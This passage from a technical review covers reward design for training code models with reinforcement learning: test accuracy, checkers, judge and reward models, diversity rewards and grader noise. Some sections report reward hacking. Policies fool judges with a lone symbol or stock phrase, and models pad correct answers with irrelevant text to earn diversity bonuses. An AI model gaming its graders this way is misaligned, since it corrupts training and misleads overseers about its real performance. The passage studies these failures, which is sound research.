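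CodeContests+ and AutoCode report accuracy only for tests and checkers combined. Wang and colleagues ran 1.72 million human submissions, already labeled correct or incorrect, on 10,166 problems. The tests in the older CodeContests dataset rejected at least 90% of correct submissions on each of more than 4,000 problems. This was partly because checkers were missing and partly because about a third of the test cases broke their problem's input rules. A correct program may crash or print nonsense on such inputs.

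Zhou and colleagues later compared several datasets on 7,538 problems and about 196,000 human submissions, half of them correct. The table shows three of these datasets, with Youden's J computed from the two error rates.

| Tests and checkers | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 46.3% | 7.7% | 0.46 |
| CodeContests+ | 31.6% | 8.6% | 0.60 |
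| AutoCode | 14.1% | 3.7% | 0.82 |

CodeContests+ rejected far fewer correct programs than its predecessor but accepted slightly more wrong ones. AutoCode did better on both measures, although its developers ran the comparison. On 720 recent Codeforces problems, with programs written by language models, AutoCode rejected 1.2% of correct programs and accepted 1.3% of wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues used a newer model to generate the tests for that trial, so the improvement may come from the model, the problems or the submissions. Without the step that selects among three candidate checkers, the share of correct programs rejected rose from 1.2% to 1.4%, which suggests that a strong model usually writes an adequate checker the first time.

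### Training with better tests and checkers

Zheng and colleagues ran the cleanest training experiment, because they changed only how outputs were compared. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, once with exact comparison and once with generated checkers. The checker ran only when exact comparison had failed, so it could only add to the set of accepted programs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt on two recent portions of LiveCodeBench.

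| Training problems | Reward | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 25.09 | 27.21 |
| 1,200 that need a checker | Exact comparison | 27.24 | 27.94 |
| Same 1,200 | With checkers | 33.15 | 32.35 |
| 26,000 of all kinds | Exact comparison | 37.19 | 34.12 |
| Same 26,000 | With checkers | 38.17 | 36.03 |

The 1,200 problems are an extreme case because Zheng and colleagues chose those on which exact comparison rejected even the reference solution. It is unsurprising that a policy learned little from them without checkers. The full set, in which about 11% of problems needed a checker, is closer to ordinary practice. The gains there were one and two points, and two points is about three of the 170 problems in version 6. The direction of the gains fits the theory, but their size in a normal mixture remains uncertain.

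Wang and colleagues changed the tests and introduced checkers at the same time. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and compared the original CodeContests tests with the new tests and checkers on the same problems. On LiveCodeBench, the model solved 95.8% of easy problems when trained with the original tests and 96.5% when trained with the new tests and checkers. The corresponding shares were 78.6% and 81.2% for medium problems, and 32.9% and 34.0% for hard ones.

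These runs show that training with a more accurate grader can produce a better model, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from checkers and how much from valid and more thorough inputs. The choice of problems also favored the new tests. Wang and colleagues used only problems on which CodeContests+ accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of incorrect ones, but they didn't require this of the old tests.

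Fu and colleagues found a similar gain with a 4-billion-parameter model. It solved 54.1% of LiveCodeBench problems before training, 57.3% after training with existing tests and 59.1% after training with their own tests. They selected 3,000 problems separately for each run, so part of the difference may come from the problems.

### Tests for a fix in a repository

A software project's developers usually write its tests. Masud and colleagues list SWE-Gym, DeepSWE and SWE-Swiss among the systems that reward a patch mainly for passing such tests. A pull request that fixes a bug often includes new tests for the fix. A dataset builder can turn the pull request into a training task by running those tests on the code before and after the fix.

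A *fail-to-pass* test fails before the reference fix is applied and passes afterward, so it shows whether a patch fixes the bug. A *pass-to-pass* test passes both times, so it shows whether the patch breaks something else. The builder accepts a task if it has at least one fail-to-pass test. During training, a patch earns the reward if it passes every test of both kinds.

This admission check shows that the tests accept the developers' fix and reject the unrepaired code, but it provides no evidence about any other patch. Even a test that compared the patch's text with the developers' text would pass the check, since it would reject the old code and accept the developers' fix.

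Real repository tests sometimes have a milder version of the same fault and reject correct fixes. Suppose a user opens an issue because a function crashes on an empty list, and asks for a clear error instead. The developers' fix raises an error with the message "list must not be empty", and their new test checks for those words. A patch whose message is "expected at least one item" resolves the issue but fails the test. A test may also call a helper function that the developers added in their fix, whose name isn't in the issue. Pass-to-pass tests can also reject a correct fix if they depend on incidental behavior that the developers' fix happened to preserve, such as the order of items in a report.

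The false-negative rate, the share of correct programs that the tests reject, is much easier to measure on contest problems. Wang and colleagues had as many as 100 correct submissions per problem and could count how many their tests rejected. Most repository issues have only one known fix, so measuring the rate there requires someone to write other fixes and confirm that they are correct by some means other than the tests being evaluated.

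## Letting a trained model judge correctness

A judge model grades a program by reading it, so it can accept a patch that resolves an issue even if the error message differs from the one a developer's test expects. It doesn't need a container and, unlike the judge in *Nemotron-Cascade*, it can work without a reference.

The argument for using a model as a judge is that recognizing a correct program is easier than specifying in advance what every correct program must do. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, using HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. The full tests accepted 1,560 of the 2,464 programs they collected. Language models then judged each program from the problem description and, separately, wrote test suites from the same description. The suites written by four Qwen2.5 models accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs.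 When the study examined one model more closely, 70% of its suites ran properly but contained wrong expected outputs.

As judges, the same four models had F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.90. F1 combines the share of accepted programs that are correct with the share of correct programs that are accepted. A judge that accepted every program would score 0.78, and two of the four models scored below that. The evidence for using a judge is stronger for the largest model, which scored 0.90 as a judge and 0.59 with its test suites. This advantage matters most when no correct solution is known. If one is available, a designer can discard any test suite that rejects it, and the remaining suites rejected at most about 5% of the other correct programs.

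Judges also extend training to tasks that have no tests. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) point out that tests usually limit training to self-contained programs, while most real code depends on outside libraries. A judge can also score qualities that tests rarely measure, such as readability.

### From pairs of programs to a reward

A reward model is a judge that outputs a single number for each program. To build one, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (*CodeScaler*, 2026) first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 problems with verified tests, and kept the programs it wrote during training. They paired programs that passed every test with programs for the same problem that failed at least one. They also used programs written for a different problem as negative examples.

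If r is the model's score, the probability it assigns to the better program winning a pair is

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d = r(better) − r(worse)

Training adjusts the model to raise this probability, which is 0.88 when the better program scores 2 points higher than the other and 0.12 when it scores 2 points lower.

Discriminative judges output a score directly, while generative judges write their verdict as text, often after a long passage of reasoning. The judge in *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) falls between the two. It reads everything an agent did in a repository and predicts one word, yes or no. Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of both words.

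Training a reward model on pairs of one correct and one wrong program doesn't teach it to score two correct programs alike, which is a drawback for a multi-ground-truth reward. In the eight-program example, suppose the model gives 12 to the loop, 10 to the call to `max`, 5 to the sorting program and 3 to each wrong program. Every correct program outscores every wrong one, but the mean is 5.25, so the sorting program gets a slightly negative advantage. CodeScaler's scores vary enough for this to happen. Correct programs average 10.94 and wrong ones 3.77, and the published figures imply a typical spread of about 4 points within each group.

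### CodeScaler against its own tests

A program that can't run will fail its tests, but a reward model may still give it a high score. Zhu and colleagues therefore give a reward of 0 to any response that doesn't have exactly one code block, or whose code doesn't parse. Other responses get ln(1 + eʳ), where r is the reward model's score. This value is always positive, so valid code always gets a higher reward than invalid code.

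They then used CodeScaler as the GRPO reward and compared it with a reward for passing all tests. The table gives the average percentage of correct programs on four benchmarks.

| Training problems | Policy | Before training | Tests as reward | CodeScaler as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 8B | 24.96 | 37.01 | 38.56 |
| DeepCoder | 14B | 31.79 | 39.12 | 43.35 |
| KodCode | 8B | 24.96 | 33.54 | 35.26 |
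| KodCode | 14B | 31.79 | 37.73 | 39.44 |
| rStarCoder | 8B | 24.96 | 35.43 | 36.07 |
| rStarCoder | 14B | 31.79 | 38.42 | 40.60 |

CodeScaler led in all six comparisons. KodCode and rStarCoder have automatically generated tests, so a judge trained on better tests may have corrected some of their errors. The DeepCoder result is more surprising because the judge's labels came from the same tests. Given one correct and one incorrect program from that dataset, the judge scored the correct one higher 87.9% of the time. Since it sometimes disagreed with the tests, its lead over them can't have come from reproducing their results more accurately.

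Zhu and colleagues attribute the reward model's success to its finer scores, which leave few groups without a training signal. But fine scores alone aren't enough. Two existing reward models, SkyworkRM and AceCodeRM, brought the 8B policy to only 29.33 and 33.19 on DeepCoder, well below its score when tests supplied the reward.

Adding the extraction and shaping steps to SkyworkRM raised its result to about 32.0. Replacing SkyworkRM with CodeScaler, a better-trained judge, while keeping both steps raised the result to 38.56. The change of judge thus contributed more than twice as much as the two steps together.

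The quality of the labels also mattered. Zhu and colleagues trained another version of the judge on programs labeled by KodCode's tests, then used that judge to train a policy on rStarCoder. This policy solved 28.19% of CodeContests problems and 11.58% of Codeforces problems, compared with 29.44% and 13.19% for the policy rewarded by tests. It did slightly better than the test-rewarded policy on LiveCodeBench.

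The final stage added 20,000 new problems that had no tests. The 8B policy reached 39.60, about one point more than with DeepCoder alone. Tests were still needed earlier to label the judge's training pairs.

### Scoring more than correctness

Paul and colleagues trained reward models on more than 350,000 pairs covering correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. Many pairs consist of code from GitHub before and after a change that developers had merged. An instruction tells the model which quality to score. The table shows how often two models of the same size rated the better program in a pair higher, where guessing would give 50%.

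| Quality | CodeScaler-8B | Themis-RM-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 87.4% | 91.8% |
| Speed | 61.3% | 83.7% |
| Memory use | 72.3% | 92.0% |
| Readability and maintainability | 73.5% | 86.1% |
| Security | 73.3% | 93.3% |

Some of this lead probably comes from training on similar data, since many of the training and test pairs were collected the same way, though from different repositories. Learning the other qualities did not make the model worse at judging correctness. A version trained only on correctness pairs scored 90.3%, slightly less than the full model.

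With separate scores, a designer can accept every correct program and use the other qualities only to rank the correct ones. With a single combined score, a readable but wrong program might rank above a clumsy but correct one. Paul and colleagues did not train a policy with these scores, so the scores' effect as rewards is unknown.

### What a generative code judge needs

Several generative judges did worse than guessing on the Themis benchmark. Paul and colleagues attribute this to the coarse scores that such judges write. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) studies how to train better judges. In each task, the judge sees two to five programs for a contest problem and earns a reward for picking the only one that passes all the tests. In training, the wrong programs passed at most half the tests and came from weaker models.

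The full method used GRPO with long reasoning, fresh judgments from the current model, and learning from both right and wrong verdicts. The table gives average accuracy over four test sets, where guessing would score about 32%.

| Training | 1.5B judge | 7B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe, up to 16,384 tokens | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| Full recipe, up to 4,096 tokens | 37.8% | 51.3% | 62.7% |
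| Ordinary short reasoning, up to 4,096 tokens | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% |
| Fixed dataset instead of fresh judgments | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% |
| Right verdicts only | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% |

Using fresh judgments instead of a fixed dataset mattered most for the smallest judge, which almost never answered correctly before training and so had little to gain from fixed data. The 14B judge lost less from using fixed data, which cut the compute for each training step to about a fifth. Long reasoning helped the 14B judge far more than the smaller ones, even with the same token limit. Learning from wrong verdicts helped judges of every size.

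The best judge picked the correct program 88.0% of the time on new problems of the kind it had trained on. Its accuracy fell to 66.8% when the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of the tests. These near misses are a concern because a policy is likely to write more of them as it improves.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues did not use their judges to train a policy. Their task also differs from grading because every list contains exactly one correct program, so the judge never has to accept two different solutions or reject a whole list.

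### How often judges are wrong

Critics worry that model judges accept too many incorrect solutions. Gupta and Joshi's survey concludes that model-based graders generally do, with exceptions, but most of its evidence comes from mathematics. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) showed models one correct and one buggy program for each task and measured how often they rejected correct code and accepted buggy code. The table lists two of the survey's mathematics results beside some of Jin and Chen's results for prompts that asked only for a yes or no.

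| Judge and test set | Subject | Correct rejected | Wrong accepted | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, MATH-500 | Mathematics | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, altered answers | Mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | Code | 26.2% | 2.4% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | Code | 35.9% | 3.7% | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | Code | 58.5% | 6.6% | 0.35 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, QuixBugs | Code | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0.20 |

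On code, these judges mostly made the opposite error and rejected correct programs. Asking for an explanation often made this worse. GPT-4o's false-negative rate on HumanEval rose from 26.2% to 58.5% when it was asked for an explanation, and to 73.2% when it was also asked for a fix. In nearly half of all false rejections, the judge reported a flaw in the program's logic, and in another 14% it invented a requirement. Current models are much stronger than the ones Jin and Chen tested, so these rates may not hold for them.

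Judges also wrongly reject some kinds of correct code more often than others. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that every judge it tested underrated human-written code. If judges favor code that looks like a model's, they may reject the unfamiliar solutions they are supposed to recognize. But in a few apparent false rejections, the judge was right and the tests had missed a bug.

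The more serious objection is that a policy can learn to fool the judge and ruin its own training. In mathematics, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found generative judges easier to fool than discriminative ones. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the worst case in that study, simple patterns fooled a judge 77.9% of the time. They also cite tests on mathematics and general reasoning in which a single symbol or a stock opening phrase replaced the answer. Llama-3-70B accepted these non-answers 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%.

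Generative judges are less clearly weaker than discriminative ones on code. When Venkatkrishna and colleagues altered wrong programs to look better and correct ones to look worse, the accuracy of their 14B generative judge fell only from 88.0% to 83.7%. On pairs from the same collection, Paul and colleagues' 8B discriminative judge chose correctly 72% to 75% of the time, and their 32B judge 81% to 83%. The judges differ in size and training, so the comparison is imperfect, but it doesn't support a general preference for discriminative judges of code.

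### Combining judges with tests

Parsing and tests can address some of these objections. CodeScaler's parsing step would keep a lone symbol from reaching a judge, but not a misleading comment inside a valid program. The reward can also depend mainly on tests, with the judge's score adding finer distinctions. Shum and colleagues give a patch 1 + s if it passes the tests, s if it fails and s − 0.5 if the agent doesn't finish, where s is the judge's score between 0 and 1. A passing patch therefore never scores below a failing one. A policy trained with this reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained with tests alone. According to Masud and colleagues, Posterior-GRPO also makes the judge's reward depend on whether the program runs successfully.

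This arrangement removes much of the original reason for using a judge. If a test wrongly rejects a correct patch, the judge can score that patch above other failing patches but not above one that passes.

The opposite arrangement uses the judge only when a stricter grader rejects a solution, as Zheng and colleagues did with their checkers. In mathematics, Gupta and Joshi report that this added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. For code, the judge could overturn the rejection of the patch with the unexpected error message. But it would assess only programs that had failed a test, including the near misses that were hardest for Aletheia's judges.

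## Rewarding a set of different correct solutions

Tests, checkers and judges usually grade one program at a time, so a policy that writes the same correct loop eight times gets the same reward as one that writes a correct mix of loops, calls to `max` and sorting programs. Some researchers want the reward to depend on producing several different correct programs, because ordinary GRPO tends to make one correct program more likely at the expense of the others.

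One argument for these rewards is that models' solutions vary little to begin with. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) sampled 50 solutions from each of 24 models for 1,000 contest problems and compared the correct ones with human solutions, typically 25 per problem. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many different programs a set contains. It is 1 if all the programs are identical and equals the size of the set if none resemble each other. The most varied model scored 4.84, and the human solutions scored 14.27.

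Variety also has practical uses. A system that can test its own output gains more from several different attempts than from repeating the same one. Engineers sometimes run several versions of a program side by side so that a bug in one doesn't bring down the whole system. Jangra and Muresan mention this use but cite evidence that varied model-written programs don't always fail independently.

### Several programs in one response

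For multi-answer reinforcement learning, the method of *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues train a model to write K different answers in a single response, after one shared stretch of reasoning. Each task has a set Y* of N valid answers, and a response containing the answers a₁ to a_K earns

R = 1[a₁ ∈ Y*] + … + 1[a_K ∈ Y*]

where each term is 1 if that answer is valid and 0 if it isn't. The reward is simply the number of correct answers. To stop the model from repeating one correct answer K times, the whole reward drops to 0 if any two answers are the same. For code, tests decide which answers are valid.

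When N and K are both 1, this is the ordinary reward for a single correct answer. When several answers are valid, the model gets the highest reward by finding as many of them as it can fit in its response.

Puri and colleagues also state that with one valid answer and several attempts (N = 1, K > 1), the reward is equivalent to pass@K, which counts a task as solved if at least one of K attempts is correct. The scoring is equivalent because the answers must differ, so at most one can match the valid answer, and the sum is 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. But pass@K normally refers to independent attempts, whereas here the model writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context. The equivalence also fails for code, where N is large. A set of three programs earns 3 if all are correct and 1 if only one is, but pass@3 counts the task as solved in both cases.

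They tested the method on MBPP with Qwen3-8B and K = 3. The table compares it with a model trained to give one answer and with the untrained model. Accuracy is measured on the first program in a response or, for independent samples, on one chosen at random.

| Training | How it produced three programs | Correct | Distinct | Accuracy | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Three separate responses | 0.98 | 2.09 | 0.29 | 512 |
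| One answer | One response | 0.95 | 1.93 | 0.35 | 695 |
| None | One response | 0.91 | 1.94 | 0.34 | 665 |
| Three answers | One response | 1.35 | 2.98 | 0.49 | 235 |

The multi-answer model did better on every measure and used less than half the tokens of three separate responses, partly because it didn't have to repeat its reasoning.

However, the single-answer baseline is weak. Its accuracy was 0.29, below the 0.34 of the untrained model with the three-answer prompt. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP with an ordinary correctness reward and reached 79.1%. They made 15 passes over the training data, while Puri and colleagues made one and capped responses at 1,536 tokens, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, much of the multi-answer model's lead may be due to the baseline's poor training. On a medical diagnosis dataset,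 where the single-answer baseline was stronger, multi-answer training found more of the valid diagnoses but lowered first-answer accuracy from 0.50 to 0.42.

The count of distinct programs also overstates the number of different approaches, because Puri and colleagues treat two programs as different if their syntax trees differ at all. In their example, the programs check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. The first and third both convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, but the third stores the text in two variables first, which is enough to change the tree. Only the second takes another approach, dividing each number by ten until nothing is left and counting the steps. That program is also wrong for zero, because it counts no digits in 0 and one in 5, and so reports that their lengths differ.

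### Training for repeated attempts

Another way to reward a set is to sample separate programs as usual but give credit according to whether the group succeeds. If a policy solves a task with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

On a single task, pass@k depends only on p, the probability that a sampled program is correct, and not on whether the correct programs differ from one another. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2026) shows that the pass@k gradient on a task is the ordinary gradient multiplied by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. It points in the same direction but gives more weight to tasks that the policy rarely solves.

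Suppose three policies each attempt two tasks four times. Policy A always solves the first task with the same program and never solves the second. Policy B solves each task half the time, always using the same program for a given task. Policy C also solves each task half the time, but is equally likely to use any of three different correct programs.

| Policy | Average accuracy | At least one success in four | Different correct programs per task |
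|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| B | 50% | 94% | 0.94 |
| C | 50% | 94% | 1.55 |

All three have the same single-attempt accuracy. Pass@k is higher for B than for A because B has some chance of solving each task, but it is the same for B and C. Distinguishing C from B requires a reward that compares the programs with one another.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) turns pass@k into a training reward. A rollout gets credit for each subset of k rollouts in its group in which it is the only correct one, so a correct rollout earns more when fewer others are correct. With k = 4, the eight programs from the first section form 70 subsets. Each of the three correct programs is the only correct one in 10 of them, so it receives 10/70, or 0.14. If only one of the eight were correct, it would receive 35/70, or 0.5.

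Llama 3.1 8B was trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval. Increasing k from 1 to 8 during training raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts from 72.8% to 79.3%, but lowered single-attempt accuracy from 67.4% to 63.6%. Gemma 2 9B showed the same trade-off.

Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, explain how this can happen even though the two gradients point in the same direction on each task. With k = 8, the multiplier is about 3.8 for a task the policy solves 10% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time, so the hard task gets about 60 times the relative weight. Because all tasks share the same model parameters, an update that helps on hard tasks can hurt on easier ones, and pass@k training gives the easier ones little weight.

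### Training for dissimilar programs

Le Bronnec and colleagues directly reward differences between programs, which they measure with JPlag, a tool that universities use to detect plagiarism in programming assignments. JPlag converts each program into a sequence of code elements and looks for shared stretches, so changing variable names, comments or spacing has little effect on the measured similarity. For two programs that filtered a list in the same way but used different names, JPlag gave a similarity of 1.00, while a measure of shared words gave 0.45.

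The diversity D of a group is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of programs, and the group's reward is

R = number of correct programs + λD

where λ sets the weight of diversity. Each program's share of the diversity term is the amount by which D would fall without it. Suppose a group contains two identical loops and a call to `max` whose similarity to the loop is 0.2. The three pairs have similarities of 1, 0.2 and 0.2, so D is 0.53. Without the call to `max`, D would be 0, so that program gets +0.53. Without one of the loops, D would rise to 0.8, so each loop gets −0.27.

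The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen3-8B solved in one attempt and within ten. TACO, like CodeContests, consists of contest problems.

| Training reward | MBPP, 1 | MBPP, 10 | CodeContests, 1 | CodeContests, 10 | TACO, 1 | TACO, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 79.1 | 88.0 | 17.4 | 33.5 | 29.2 | 48.2 |
| Walder and Karkhanis's pass@k | 79.3 | 97.1 | 15.0 | 32.0 | 25.5 | 51.0 |
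| Correctness and JPlag diversity | 90.0 | 98.5 | 20.3 | 35.8 | 30.3 | 55.5 |

Here the diversity reward also improved single-attempt accuracy, unlike pass@k training on the contest problems. But with a third model, Olmo3-7B, the diversity reward helped on MBPP and made almost no difference to single-attempt accuracy on the other two benchmarks. Across five runs of Qwen3-4B on TACO, the single-attempt gain was within the usual variation between runs, but the ten-attempt gain, from 40.8% to 46.7%, was well outside it.

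Qwen3-4B rose from 72.4% to 93.2% on MBPP, a far larger gain than on either set of contest problems. The size of this gain calls for some caution because MBPP has only a few tests per task, and Le Bronnec and colleagues acknowledge that weak tests can reward programs that don't fully solve a problem. Running the accepted programs on stricter tests would show how much of the gain remains.

It is also unclear whether the gain came from a wider range of algorithms. In shorter trials with Qwen3-4B on MBPP, rewarding correctness alone gave a single-attempt score of 75.1%, and the JPlag reward gave 93.2%. A crude reward for using different words gave 86.5%, well over half of the improvement. A reward based on the Vendi score, which is meant to capture deeper differences, gave only 76.3% and did not raise the Vendi score itself. Discouraging repetition during training may matter more than encouraging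 any particular kind of difference.

### How different are two programs?

Each measure of difference has a weakness that a policy might exploit. Renaming a variable changes which words two programs share, and storing a value before using it changes the syntax tree. JPlag mostly ignores names, but it can still score the same algorithm as different if the control flow is rearranged. Comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent code, can capture more than surface features, but the results are hard to interpret. Jangra and Muresan trained their embedding model on labels from other language models. Given one pair of programs that a panel of such models had labeled different and one pair it had labeled similar, the embedding model ranked the two pairs correctly about 73% of the time.

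Labels that describe a program's method come closer to what programmers mean by a different solution. DivAlgo labels each program's general approach, techniques and data structures, using lists of 13, 64 and 22 options respectively. But a language model assigns the labels, so using them as a reward would bring back the problems of a trained judge.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, avoid some of these problems by working in a narrower field, optimization problems such as planning delivery routes. A program there can call an existing solver, use a specialized exact algorithm or search for a good approximate answer. The policy declares which strategy it is using, and a correct program earns a bonus based on

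−log(q) / log(N)

where N is the number of correct programs in the group and q is the share of them that use the same strategy. If six of eight correct programs call a solver, this comes to 0.14 for each of them, while the only one that uses approximate search gets 1. A set of rules compares the declared strategy with the code. A program that claims to use approximate search but calls an exact solver gets no bonus.

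Zhang and colleagues also reward unusual running times among programs with the same strategy. Running time is a much looser measure, since two versions of one algorithm can run at different speeds. They report that this reward did not lead the policy to write slow programs.

### Does anyone want more than one program?

A programmer who asks for a function usually wants a single working version. Barakat and colleagues add that many systems can't practically make repeated attempts or have no reliable way to pick the best one. In these cases, a gain in pass@16 doesn't make up for a loss in single-attempt accuracy.

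Supporters can answer that variety is useful during training even if the user sees only one program. Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. The final model did better over several attempts without losing accuracy on the first. On a set of visual puzzles where ordinary training had made little progress, training with k = 8 throughout raised Llama's single-attempt accuracy from 3% to 30%. This argument is most convincing for hard tasks, where the policy still has to find a first solution, and hardly applies to a model that already solves most of its tasks in one attempt.

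The other common complaint is that a diversity bonus encourages superficial variation, like the pointless left and right turns in Bunel and colleagues' Karel programs. Direct evidence comes from mathematics, where Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, found that a model rewarded for correct final answers and for diversity learned to give the answer and then add irrelevant text. In code, Le Bronnec and colleagues found no general increase in program length, and JPlag diversity rose among the correct programs alone, from 0.275 to 0.921 for Qwen3-8B on MBPP. These results are evidence against padding and against variety made up of wrong programs, but they don't rule out needless restructuring.

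Most designers now tie the diversity bonus to correctness. When Le Bronnec and colleagues rewarded diversity alone, the programs became more varied, but almost none of them worked. Their main reward still gives credit to an unusual program that fails its tests, whereas Zhang and colleagues give the bonus only to correct programs. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) does the same and also caps the bonus. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) requires a minimum quality and penalizes excessive length and bad formatting.

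Even when only correct programs earn a reward, the designer must decide how much to reward variety. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that multiplying each reward by a diversity score can rank a worse policy above a nearly perfect one. Suppose a correct program earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the multiplier is the chance that another sample from the policy would be different. A policy that always writes the same correct program then scores 0, while one that writes each of two correct programs 40% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time scores 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Adding the diversity score to the reward instead of multiplying avoids the score of 0, but the designer must then find a weight large enough to have an effect and small enough not to reduce accuracy.

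Prompting can produce some of this variety without a special reward. When Jangra and Muresan repeatedly asked Gemma-4-31B for a solution unlike those it had already written, it reached 70.5% of the human Vendi score on problems where the model and humans each had at least 25 correct solutions. A team that only occasionally needs several programs could start with such a prompt and leave the training reward unchanged.

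## Does accepting more solutions keep training stable?

Researchers call a training run stable if its reward keeps rising, if the policy keeps writing varied programs, or if the run avoids collapse, a sharp and lasting drop in accuracy. A run can be stable in one sense but not another. For example, a policy that always solves a task with the same loop earns full reward but has no variety, and a policy can earn increasing reward from a faulty judge while solving fewer problems.

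There is fairly good evidence that accepting more correct solutions helps reward rise during training, weaker evidence that it helps prevent collapse, and hardly any that it helps keep solutions varied. It might be expected to help with all three, because training penalizes fewer correct programs and rewards more than one style.

### How grading errors change the share of wrong programs

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out what GRPO does when the grader makes mistakes. Let p be the probability that the policy writes a wrong program for a given task. The grader rejects a correct program with probability a and accepts a wrong one with probability b. Youden's J, defined as 1 − a − b, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts programs at random.

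A rollout earns the reward with probability

q = (1 − a)(1 − p) + bp = (1 − a) − Jp

and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(q(1 − q)). A correct program earns 1 − a on average, which is Jp above the mean. A wrong program earns b on average, which is J(1 − p) below the mean. GRPO divides both differences by σ, so the average advantages are

correct program: +Jp / σ
wrong program: −J(1 − p) / σ

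and the gap between them is J / σ. For small updates with learning rate η, this gap changes the share of wrong programs at each step by

change in p = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)² × C

where C is a positive number that depends on how concentrated the correct and the wrong programs are on a few types. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice for two reasons. The policy learns about a type of program only as often as it writes one, and a probability close to 0 or 1 barely moves when the model's internal scores change.

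Only J can be negative in this formula, so its sign determines the direction of training. If J is above 0, the share of wrong programs falls toward zero. If J is exactly 0, their share does not change on average. If J is below 0, the grader rewards wrong programs more often than correct ones, and the share of wrong programs rises toward 100%.

Rad and colleagues summarize the result as "rate, not fate", meaning that while J stays positive, errors slow training but do not change where it ends. Reference matching has a J of 0.33 in the eight-program example, so by this account errors should slow its training without changing the final result.

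The result holds only if the policy already writes a correct program now and then, because p stays at 1 if it starts there. It also requires training without a KL penalty. With the penalty, training settles at a balance between the reward and the pull toward the reference model, so the policy still writes some wrong programs. A less accurate grader then generally means a worse final policy, however long training lasts.

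### Deliberate errors in Python training

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with groups of eight and no KL penalty. They ran the real tests and then changed some of the verdicts at random. They did five runs of 1,410 updates for each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems.

| J | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | Solved after training |
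|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The direction of training matched the sign of J in every row. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't confirm that noisy runs end in the same place as clean ones, because every run stopped after two passes through the data.

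The two rows with a J of 0.3 are the most relevant to the width of the accepted set. The model gained 3.2 points when the grader rejected 70% of correct programs, but only 1.8 when it accepted 70% of wrong ones. Rad and colleagues link the difference to how fast wrong programs disappear late in training, but their formula predicts the opposite at that stage, with the last wrong programs disappearing faster when the grader never rejects a correct one.

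The formula fits better at the start of training. At an accuracy of 12.8%, J / σ is 1.56 for the grader that rejects too much and 0.68 for the one that accepts too much, which gives 83% of its rewards to wrong programs. These J / σ values assume very large groups. In groups of eight, the strict grader would leave nearly three-quarters of groups without any reward, which reduces its advantage to about 1.25 to 1.

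Widening the set of accepted solutions usually lowers the false negative rate and raises the false positive rate. A change that accepts an additional 10% of all correct programs and an additional 10% of all wrong ones does not change J, but on this evidence it would probably make training slightly worse, at least while the policy is weak.

### How much random error can training absorb?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied the pattern of the errors as well as their rate. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems with three tests each and rewarded the fraction of tests passed. In their main experiment, the training system sometimes flipped every test result between pass and fail for a group of rollouts.

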